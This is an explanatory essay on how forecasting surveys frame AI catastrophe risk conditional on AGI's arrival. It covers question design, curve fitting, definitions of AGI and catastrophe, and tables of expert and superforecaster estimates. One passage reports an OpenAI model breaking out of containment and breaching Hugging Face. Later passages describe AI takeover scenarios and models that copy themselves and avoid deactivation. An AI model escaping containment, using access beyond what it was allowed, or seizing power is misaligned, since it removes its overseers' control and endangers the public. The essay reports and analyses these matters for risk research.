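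Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled the bias as a similar mixture and reported preliminary evidence that a correction based on their model reduces it. If the bias takes this form, it may also help to ask about arrival only through yes-or-no cutoffs. Each question then has two answers, so the pull is always towards 50% and cancels when an analyst subtracts the probability for one cutoff from the probability for the next. The forecaster above would report 17.2% for AGI by 2030, 39.6% by 2040 and 59.6% by 2060. Subtracting gives 22.4% for the 2030s and 20% for 2040 to 2060, in the same ratio as the 28% and 25% she believes. The two ends of the range remain distorted. For example, the 17.2% for AGI by 2030 is nearly twice her real 9%.

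### The row of sliders

The risk answers, by contrast, don't have to add up to a fixed total. A respondent can put 90% in all five periods or 5% in all five. Each slider covers two outcomes, catastrophe or none, so someone with no idea of the risk would be drawn towards 50% on every slider, however many periods there are. This would flatten her curve and move it towards 50%.

People may count this way when they answer conditional questions. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people often divide the possibilities into interchangeable events, remove those the condition rules out, and count the rest. Grouping the events differently changed participants' answers. Told that AGI arrives in the 2030s, someone who thinks of two outcomes, disaster and success, might lean towards a 50% risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks of extinction, permanent rule by machines, a good future and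 a world much like today's might also reach 50%, since two of the four are catastrophes. If she forgot about rule by machines, she would lean towards a third.

Earlier answers can also affect later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an expert's stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's actual belief, an equal share of the probability, and two of the expert's previous answers. In two sets of expert forecasts, the size of the bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Anchoring persisted even when the questionnaire was carefully designed.

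Lifland's sliders appeared in date order, so respondents could easily use each answer as a starting point for the next. Suppose a respondent believes the risks are 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, but moves only four fifths of the way from her last answer to her real belief. She will report 90%, 82%, 64%, 37% and 15%. This carryover makes a falling curve smoother and less steep. It can't explain why the curve falls, because someone who believed the risk was 60% in every period would report 60% each time.

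Lifland's title asks how the level of AI risk varies with timelines, and the Metaculus title asks how it depends on arrival time. Someone who had never considered the matter would probably take this as a hint that the risk does vary, and would see Lifland's own steadily falling numbers just below. Of the 31 people who answered every question, 27 never raised their estimate from one period to the next. This may reflect a widely shared belief that more time helps, but the layout would also encourage it, and the answers alone can't separate the two explanations.

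*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that different framings have produced substantially different results in surveys of AI experts. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether the choice of arrival periods changes estimates of AI risk.

An organiser could easily test whether dividing a period changes the answers by asking half the respondents about AGI from 2025 to 2040 and the other half about 2025 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040 separately, collecting arrival probabilities from everyone. Each person's two risks in the second group could then be combined into one, weighted by that person's arrival probabilities. If the division makes no difference, the average of these combined risks should be close to the first group's average answer. To test whether the row of sliders caused the fall in risk from the early periods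 to the late ones, the organiser could show each person only one period, chosen at random, under a title that doesn't mention timing. If the average risk still fell about as steeply, the layout would be an unlikely cause. This second test needs far more people than a forum thread attracts, since Lifland's 45 respondents would have supplied nine answers for each period.

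## Exact dates, continuous curves and deadlines counted from arrival

When a question specifies the exact date AGI arrives, respondents give one point on their risk curve instead of an average over several years. The condition also stays the same as time passes, whereas a cutoff such as "by a given year" covers a shrinking range of possible arrival dates.

In February 2023, *Prediction Thread* opened by asking about the risk of an "extinction level catastrophe" if AGI was developed at any time before 2100. It then asked about AGI arriving on 1 January 2030. It defined neither AGI nor the catastrophe. By 1 March, 26 people had answered the opening question, with a median of 41% and an average of 45%. For AGI on 1 January 2030, the median was 50% and the average 53%. The 2030 figures should be higher if people think early AGI is more dangerous, but the organiser gave a count only for the opening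 question, so some of the gap may come from different people answering.

### Adding a developer or a technique

The thread then kept the date and added one detail at a time.

| Detail added to "AGI on 1 January 2030" | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 53% |
| Google, Microsoft (including OpenAI) or Meta builds it | 63% | 56% |
| The US government or military builds it | 60% | 56% |
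| University researchers without close ties to either build it | 50% | 53% |
| It uses RLHF much as in 2023, with no other breakthrough | 60% | 52% |
| It uses a new paradigm of machine learning | 50% | 50% |
| Its purpose is to be a general assistant or worker | 50% | 51% |
| Its only task is to be an oracle, and it acts like one in training | 28% | 36% |

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its output. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It was the only detail that changed both figures by much. (The organiser reported its average as 36% in one place and 30% in another.)

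The other differences are weaker evidence than the medians suggest. Specifying RLHF raised the median by ten points but lowered the average by one. About half of all the answers in the thread were below 10% or above 90%, and with so few people near the middle, one person changing their mind can move the median a lot. For example, if the four middle answers out of 26 are 40%, 45%, 55% and 70%, the median is 50%. If the person at 45% moves to 90%, the median rises to 62.5%, while the average rises by less than two points.

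The plain question's average of 53% is above the averages for both RLHF and a new paradigm, even though AGI in 2030 would have to use either something like current methods or something else. Each respondent's answers could still be consistent. For example, one person might think current methods carry a 90% risk and new ones 10%, and be sure that AGI will use current methods. Another might think new methods carry a 90% risk and current ones 10%, and be sure that AGI will use new ones. Both would answer 90% to the plain question, although the average for each method is 50%.

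Two further questions were about money. If someone had donated $10 billion that day on the advice of a leading alignment researcher, the median respondent thought the risk would fall by 3% of its value, for example from 50% to 48.5%. For $1 trillion, the median reduction was 20%. Unlike the oracle question, these are about what an action would achieve. A developer willing to build only an oracle might be more careful in other ways too, so a regulator can't infer from the gap between 50% and 28% how much forcing a careless developer to build only an oracle would reduce the risk.

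### One date and many possible worlds

An exact date makes the question read like a news report from the future, and a reader will naturally start to imagine other details, such as which company made the announcement, what kind of system it was and who was in government. The question leaves these details open, so her answer should average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that a large company would be responsible, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 60%, and a 30% chance that somebody else would be, in which case it is 20%. She should answer 48%, but if she pictures only the most likely developer, she will answer 60%.

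The thread offers a rough check for this error. If everyone had pictured a large technology company when answering the plain question, naming one would not have changed their answers. The average rose by only three points when one was named. That could mean that respondents had pictured such a company from the start, or that they had considered all the possible developers and decided it hardly mattered which one succeeded.

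The precision of an exact date is mostly illusory. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving during 2030 gives it about a 1 in 7,300 chance of arriving on any particular day that year, and people will probably argue for years about which day it was. A sensible respondent reads the question as "around the start of 2030". Wording it that way loses nothing and makes respondents less likely to picture a single scene.

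### Filling in the curve between two answers

To learn the risk of catastrophe for each possible year of AGI's arrival, an organiser could ask about several dates and interpolate, or have respondents draw a curve or submit a mathematical function. No large survey appears to have used any of these methods for this purpose.

Interpolation takes the least effort from respondents. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrives in 2030 and 30% if it arrives in 2050. Here are four curves that fit both answers exactly.

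| AGI arrives in | Straight line | Constant change in log-odds | Same percentage fall each year | Levelling off at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2040 | 45% | 44.5% | 42% | 38% |
| 2050 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2070 | 0% | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| 2100 | Below zero | 2% | 5% | 25% |

The straight line falls by 1.5 percentage points a year, reaches zero in 2070 and then gives negative risks, which are impossible. The second curve lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount each year, so it can approach zero but never cross it. When the risk falls from 60% to 30% over twenty years, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43, a factor of 3.5. Dividing by 3.5 again gives odds of 0.12 in 2070, or a risk of 11%. The third curve removes 3.4% of the remaining risk every year, so the risk halves every two decades. In the fourth, only the part of the risk above 25% shrinks,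 as it might for someone who thinks extra time solves some problems but not others.

For 2040, which falls between the respondent's two answers, the first two curves differ by half a point and all four lie within seven points of each other. For 2070 they range from 0% to 26%, and nothing the respondent said favours one over another. Any estimate an analyst publishes of her risk for 2070 therefore depends on which curve the analyst chose.

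The choice of curve affects overall risk most for people with long timelines. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive around 2030, 2050 or 2070, and she gives these dates probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Her overall risk is 27% with the straight line and 37% with the curve that levels off. If her probabilities are instead 80%, 15% and 5%, the two figures are 52.5% and 54%. A third question, about 2070, would remove most of the problem.

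### What happened when researchers fitted curves to timelines

Researchers have more experience with fitting curves to arrival dates. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts turn these into a full arrival distribution. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how well the earlier curves fit the answers. Earlier analyses used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can match two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. In the worst cases, the curve matched two and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Respondents never saw the fitted curves.

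When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that passed through all three answers, the combined forecast barely changed. That is less reassuring for risk than for timelines, because a few answers constrain a risk curve much less. The probability that AGI has arrived by a given year can only rise as the year gets later, which rules out many shapes, while a risk curve may rise, fall or do both.

The survey also shows that answers depend on the direction of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's median was a 50% chance within 20 years. The second group's median was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. A survey could also ask for risk curves in either direction, as the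 risk if AGI arrives in 2040 or as the arrival year at which the risk drops to 30%. Some people couldn't answer the second version, because they think the risk never drops that far or was never that high.

Respondents who draw their own curves can see what their answers imply. Someone who extends her line to zero in 2070, for example, may notice that she doesn't believe it. But a drawn line has a value for every year, including years she has never thought about, and nobody looking at it later can tell which parts she meant. An organiser could ask her to mark the stretches where she was guessing.

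### Submitting a function

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools at the research group QURI, proposed in *Scorable Functions* that forecasters submit short computer programs instead of numbers. A platform would run the program whenever someone wanted a forecast for a particular date or condition. In one of his examples, a forecaster is asked whether an event will happen in 2024 and wants her forecast to fall gradually from 90% in January to 10% by December. She would normally have to update it by hand or write a bot that submits a new number every day. With a program, she can submit all her forecasts at once, and readers can see in January what she expects to forecast in October.

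For AGI, the function would take an arrival year and return a risk. The log-odds curve above can be written in one line as odds of catastrophe = 1.5 × 3.5^(−(t − 2030)/20), where t is the arrival year. Two more inputs could specify the developer and the training method. A single submission could then replace the separate variants in *Prediction Thread* and extend them to every other date.

One commenter objected that even good programmers find it hard to express a forecast as a function, because most forecasters rely on intuitions about particular events. He imagined someone who expects life expectancy to follow its recent trend until a cure for cancer arrives around 2030, then jump by three years in rich countries and, two years later, by a year and a half in poor ones. He suggested that this sentence describes the view better than any code would. Gooen replied that nobody could score the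 sentence, because it doesn't include any uncertainty. He thought a simple linear or exponential model with suitable uncertainty would give about 90% of the benefit.

His reply is persuasive for life expectancy, where decades of data show which simple model fits, but less so for AI risk. The straight line and the exponential curve in the table are both simple models, yet they give 0% and 15% for 2070. AGI will arrive at most once, so experience can test only one point on the curve. The sudden jumps also matter more for AI risk. Somebody who expects a treaty on AI around 2035 may think AGI would be much safer in 2036 than in 2034, and a smooth curve would hide that belief.

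Gooen has since become much less enthusiastic. He now expects people to ask a language model for a forecast when they need one, and thinks rating the model itself may make more sense than rating any function it writes.

### Risk curves in planning models

Some researchers who study how to time spending or deployment already use risk curves, though they choose the shapes themselves. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool that calculates how quickly funders should spend. In the tool, the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives in year t is an S-shaped function of how prepared the world is by then. Preparedness depends on the stock of safety research and of influence over AI developers. The tool multiplies this probability by the probability that AGI arrives in year t and adds up the results over all years.

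A user doesn't enter a risk for 2040. She enters the probability of success if AGI arrived this year, and a number for how steeply success rises with preparedness. Cook and Corlouer used three settings:

| Difficulty | Success if AGI came this year | Steepness | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

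The last column follows from the formula, in which each unit of preparedness raises the log-odds of success by the steepness. If preparedness grew by the same amount every year, the risk would follow the log-odds curve from the earlier example. In the model, however, preparedness depends on what funders do. Influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years, so if funders stopped spending, later AGI arrivals could become more dangerous.

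The 10% for success this year covers only worlds where people's actions could change the outcome, because Cook and Corlouer tell users to set aside worlds in which AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does. Someone who gives each of those two kinds of world a 30% chance, and success a 10% chance in the remaining 40% of worlds, would tell a survey that success has a probability of 34%. The assumed S shape also affects the advice. Rich funders in the model spend faster than poor ones, mainly because they can quickly reach the steep middle of the curve, where extra preparedness helps most.

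Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes instead that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage for each year people delay launching the system. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, made the same assumption, using 10% a year as an illustration. At that rate, a 60% risk from launching in 2030 would fall to about 7% if the launch were delayed until 2050. The medians in Lifland's 2022 thread fall by only about 2% a year between the late 2020s and the middle of the century, so his respondents expected waiting to reduce the risk much less.

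Bostrom's more detailed model shows an ambiguity in every question that gives AGI a single date. The model separates the time until AGI is ready to deploy from any deliberate pause before deployment, and it assumes that safety improves fastest early in the pause, when researchers can test the actual system. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, falls by 5% of its current value each year until AGI is ready, and then halves in the first year of a pause. If AGI is ready after ten years and launched at once, the risk is 30%. If it is ready after nine years and held back for one, the risk is 16%. AGI launches on the same day in both cases, so a respondent told only the date when it is "developed" can't tell which case to consider.

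### Counting the deadline from arrival

A curve also needs a rule for how long after AGI arrives a catastrophe still counts. The Metaculus question "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" covers the same length of time whenever AGI arrives, whereas a calendar deadline covers more time if AGI arrives earlier. If AGI brought a constant 2% chance of extinction each year after its arrival, the right answer to the Metaculus question would be 9.6% whether AGI came in 2030 or 2069. With a deadline at the end of 2099, the right answer would be about 76% for arrival in 2030 and 46% for arrival in 2069.

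Forecasts on will_aldred's question have stayed low. The median was 1% in October 2024, with 70 forecasters. The question stood at 2% a year later, with 142 forecasters, and Metaculus displayed 1% in October 2026, with 168. The average in 2024 was 13.2%, much higher than the median. If both 2024 figures give each forecaster equal weight, the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%.

Because the question covers every arrival date, a forecaster's answer doesn't show how she thinks the risk varies with the date. She could answer 1% because she thinks the risk is 1% whenever AGI arrives. She could also answer 1% because she thinks AGI has a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2028, with a risk of 5% if it does and 0.2% if it arrives later. In the second case, her answer would drop to 0.2% if AGI did not arrive before 2028, as it might if the question had a cutoff.

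Five years may also be too short. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters estimated when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. Their median was February 2046, with a quarter of the probability before May 2033. A year later, the site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. If AGI arrives then, the five years end in November 2035. On these figures, between a quarter and a half of the probability of extinction falls before that deadline. The 1% or 2% therefore covers only part of the risk of extinction from AGI, and it excludes catastrophes that leave survivors.

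The question may also be scheduled to resolve too early. Metaculus plans to resolve it on 1 January 2036, but the five years will be over by then only if AGI arrives before 2031. Forecasters' median arrival date is November 2030, which implies almost even odds that Metaculus will have to postpone the resolution or settle the question early.

When a deadline is counted from AGI's arrival, the answer also depends on which system counts as AGI. Metaculus has a separate forecast for "weakly general" AI, with a median of September 2027, more than three years earlier than for the stronger version. The median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28 months, with a 25% chance that it exceeds 117 months. A five-year deadline counted from weak AGI could easily pass before anyone has built the kind of system that worries people most.

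To compare arrival dates fairly, an organiser can combine exact dates with deadlines counted from arrival, asking separately for the risk of extinction within five years of arrival if AGI comes in 2028, 2035 and 2050. Asking the same questions about the twenty years after arrival would show whether respondents think later AGI is safer or only that it would take longer to cause extinction.

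## How arrival and catastrophe are defined

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared this with two forecasts that do have definitions. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave 2028 for AI that can replace the programmers at an AI company. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 2050 for AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050, because the forecasters also disagree about AI itself. But a respondent asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2030 needs to know which definition to use, since few people in the field would be surprised if AI could replace programmers by then, while most of the institute's panel would be surprised if it met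 their definition.

### What has to happen for AGI to arrive

The Future Fund defined AGI as cheap AI that either can replace all human workers or transforms the world as profoundly. The institute used the same definition in its survey after the 2022 persuasion tournament. Replacing all workers, including plumbers and nurses, would require good robots as well as good software.

The same survey included questions about transformative AI, or TAI, which the institute defined by economic growth. Hadshar reports that world output in some year has to exceed 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. If a depression cut output from 100 to 80 and it rebounded to 96 a year later, that 20% growth wouldn't qualify, because output would still be below its old peak. Steady growth of 14% a year wouldn't qualify either, though it would double the world economy about every five years. The definition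 doesn't mention AI, so growth from any source would count. An AI that destroyed civilisation before output passed the threshold would not count as transformative.

Growth is also an ambiguous sign of danger. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics which events by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). More than half of each group thought it irrelevant whether US growth averaged at least 4% a year. One participant pointed out that large economic gains could mean that companies had made AI safe enough to use widely, or only that AI had become more capable. Growth of 15% would be far stronger evidence that AI was capable, but it still wouldn't show whether AI was safe.

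For its standing panel, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that performs non-physical jobs as well as top professionals did in 2025. If the year weren't fixed, the standard could keep rising as people used AI to get better at their jobs. The definition leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so it could be met well before the Future Fund's.

Metaculus uses sets of tests instead. The table puts its two main questions beside the other definitions.

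| Arrival means | Who forecast it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four fairly narrow tests | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical jobs | The institute's panel, 2026 | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
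| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, 2023 | 88% (worried) and 90% (sceptics) by 2100 |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, 2023 | Median 2045 (worried) and 2450 (sceptics) |

The last two rows are the most useful because the same people answered both questions. The groups give almost the same date for when AI will surpass people at cognitive work, but their dates for when it will take over from people are 405 years apart. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

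An organiser would learn very little more by asking for the risk given AI that meets the cognitive definition than by asking for the overall risk. The median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. If every such catastrophe requires AI of this kind, and we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the risks given its arrival by 2100 are 20/88, or 23%, and 0.12/90, or 0.13%. The worried group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' with or without the condition. A condition that AI replaces humans as the main force by 2100 could matter much more. The typical worried participant already expects that, but the typical sceptic would have to imagine it happening 350 years earlier than they expect, and might well give a much higher risk.

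### Feasible, built, on sale and in use

AGI could become feasible years before anyone builds it, and a company could build it long before selling it. This may partly explain why Good Judgment's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI. The institute's panel's forecasts are about a commercially available system, and the growth test for TAI requires wide use.

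The definition of arrival affects the risk as well as the date. For example, in 1,000 hypothetical futures where AGI becomes feasible, nobody builds it in 200. The other 800 have a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in each of three periods: between building AGI and selling it, between the first sales and an economic boom, and after the boom begins.

| Condition | Futures that satisfy it | Catastrophes among them | Risk |
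|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible | 1,000 | 217 | 22% |
| Somebody builds it | 800 | 217 | 27% |
| It goes on sale | 720 | 137 | 19% |
| It produces a boom | 648 | 65 | 10% |

The danger is the same in every row, but the risk changes with the condition. It first rises, because the second condition excludes futures in which nobody builds AGI, and then falls, because the later conditions exclude futures that have already ended in disaster. Beckstead avoided the second effect by counting any AI that causes an existential catastrophe as AGI. The figures would be different if the boom itself caused most of the danger, for example because governments and armies handed their decisions to AI.

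Under the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI would not count as having "arrived" if a company built it but kept it for its own research, however dangerous the system was. A catastrophe inside an AI company could therefore come before "arrival", and this is now plausible. The institute reports that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model in 2026, and that some panel members took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

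### Metaculus's weakly general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests for a single system. The system must pass a version of the Turing test, match people at identifying what pronouns refer to in ambiguous sentences, reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, and learn to complete the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. It must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game.

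In mid-2023 The Decoder reported that Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its forecast at the start of 2020. The question stayed open after that date, and AI Forecast Ledger's tracker of public predictions, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), still listed it as pending on 4 September. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved only six weeks earlier, while its date for the stronger version, previously June 2033, moved more than two and a half years earlier.

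AI in 2026 was arguably at least weakly general. Blockchain News reported in February that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick considered several of the milestones already met. The question also requires someone to test a single system on all the milestones and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to test their systems on an old Atari game. Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) that an OpenAI model broke out of containment in July and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. So systems can do alarming things before the condition "weakly general AI exists" is officially met.

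A company could also train one network on the four tests, which the question doesn't forbid, and get a system that is good at little else. Defenders of the question reply that the tests are deliberately unlike one another, so a single system that passes them all would probably manage many other tasks. That was a reasonable guess in 2020, but such a system needn't be able to improve itself, deceive its makers or run a company. Someone who estimates the risk given weak AGI by 2027 is therefore basing the estimate mostly on the date.

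The stronger question includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, questions from many fields, programming problems and the model car. It is a better guide to general ability, though an AI that was excellent at research and hacking would fail if it couldn't control a robot's hands. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* showed a 76% chance that the market's creator won't be comfortable calling the winning system AGI, but only seven people had traded, so the figure reflects little more than a few opinions.

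A condition closer to the feared behaviour may be more informative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that METR or a similar organisation concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The sceptics' median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would then rise from 0.1% to 1%. However, sceptics gave this condition only a 1% chance, so it has the usual drawback of an unlikely condition. The worried group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if experts of its choosing agreed by 2030 that somebody had found a theoretical solution to alignment, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change.

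Other researchers have used conditions that are easier to measure. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how several hypothetical accelerations in AI research would affect society. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast risks. Each model predicts the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then forecasts the risk if the score turns out high. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Everyone will know the score in six months, but they may not know whether AGI has arrived. A high score is a much smaller change in the world than AGI, though, so the increase is weak evidence about the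 risk from AGI.

### Which disasters count

Respondents in the 2022 tournament estimated the likelihood of two outcomes from AI: a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts.

| Deadline | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction |
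|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |

Superforecasters judged the catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. Teams in the tournament argued that it would be extremely hard for AI to reach every remote community. Presumably more of them could imagine it doing so with the technology of 2100. An analyst therefore can't use one ratio to convert catastrophe figures into extinction figures.

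Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher probability estimates. Axios reported a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the threshold as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest severity level that any type of harm reached, so a global loss of privacy could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but there catastrophe meant the deaths of roughly 800 million people or more.

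"Existential catastrophe" is harder to define than a death toll. In their project with the worried and sceptical groups, Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that either annual world output or the population would stay below a threshold ($1 trillion or one million people, respectively) for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

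The institute explained this choice in reply to a reader. It had wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, it still couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the loss of that potential. Its advisers who were worried about AI thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what concerned them.

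The reader thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. He argued that in a typical takeover the economy would boom and the AIs would probably keep some people alive. They might kill billions and leave the survivors a tiny share of the universe's resources, which could still support a vast population. Or they might never kill anyone, and gain nearly all power by working, trading and acquiring legal rights. In these futures, neither output nor population would fall below the institute's limits, yet humanity would have permanently lost control. He suggested counting a takeover if the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The institute agreed that the definition should be based on control of resources and power. The reader added that the AIs must also be misaligned or not have been intended as successors.

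These additions matter because some people would welcome a handover to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, and warned that not every participant would regard this as bad. A separate forecast of disempowerment, such as the one on the institute's dashboard, lets respondents give its probability without first deciding whether it should be grouped with extinction.

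### Caused by AI, or by anything

In 2026 the institute collected forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, both from AI and from any cause.

| Forecast | From AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Panel's experts, by 2100 | 5% | 10% |
| Panel's experts, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | 15% |
| Four AI models, by 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
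| Four AI models, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Leaving out the words about AI would raise these answers by between about 40% and 110%. If the words stay in, respondents must decide what AI has to do to count as the cause. For the AI models, the Forecasting Research Institute specified that AI must be the proximate cause. That might exclude a pandemic in which terrorists use AI to design the virus and release it themselves. Some members of the human panel found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they thought AI was becoming involved in every route to disaster. Others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial.

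A question about any cause avoids this dispute, and an analyst can still estimate AI's contribution by asking it under two conditions. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI in the slow scenario, where the risk from AI by 2100 was 2%. That implies a total of roughly 7%, compared with 15% in the rapid scenario. The difference of eight points matches the rise in AI risk from 2% to 10%, so experts apparently didn't expect rapid progress to change the other risks much overall. (This is only approximate, because a median share and a median risk may come from different people.)

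The institute's survey after the 2022 tournament didn't allow such a comparison, although its results look as if they do.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23) |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23) |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23) |
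| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23) |

Hadshar reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they assumed AGI or TAI by 2070. But the first row comes from the tournament, where extinction had to be caused by AI and included a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The other rows come from the later survey, which did not specify a cause.

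The tournament's superforecasters also forecast extinction by 2100 from any cause with no condition, and their median was 1%, the same as in the follow-up, which assumed AGI. The match probably doesn't show that assuming AGI made no difference, because many respondents must have had AI in mind when they answered a question about AGI.

The tournament's forecasts for other causes allow a rough correction. Nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to 0.09%. Subtracting that from the 1% given AGI leaves 0.91% for AI, four times the unconditional 0.225%. Another way to estimate the risk from everything else is to subtract the tournament's 0.38% for AI from its 1% total, which gives 0.62%. The AI risk given AGI would then be 0.38%, or 1.7 times the unconditional figure. Medians don't add up exactly, and not all the tournament's superforecasters answered the follow-up, but the true increase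 could easily be much less than fourfold. Hadshar also states that superforecasters raised their figure more than tenfold, but this compares 3% by 2200 with 0.225% by 2100, so it includes an extra century.

Superforecasters gave the same answers for TAI as for AGI, while experts gave lower ones for TAI. The experts may have reasoned that a world with 15% growth had already survived the most dangerous period, as in the example of the 1,000 futures. They may also have thought TAI was less capable than AGI. With only 23 people, a few answers could account for the difference.

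### How long the catastrophe may take

The two deadlines in the follow-up show how respondents spread the danger over time. If AGI arrives in 2055, 45 years remain before 2100. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 is then about 0.02% a year, and the two points they added for the next century come to about the same rate. They answered as though AGI brought a small, permanent danger, or perhaps as though they were thinking of the ordinary risk of extinction from all causes. The experts' 6% is about 0.13% a year until 2100, but the one point they added for the next century is only 0.01% a year, as though nearly all the danger came within a few decades of arrival.

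The two essay contests set no deadline, and without one this difference could reverse which group seems more worried. A constant risk of 0.02% a year adds up to 63% over 5,000 years and eventually approaches 100%. If the experts' yearly risk kept falling steeply, their total would stay near 7%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar when they asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried participants spent 31. Over eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. The groups came much closer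 to agreeing on other questions.

| Outcome | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of a broader set of harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The broader set included extinction through AI, whether intentional, accidental or through misuse. It also included misaligned AI halving the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

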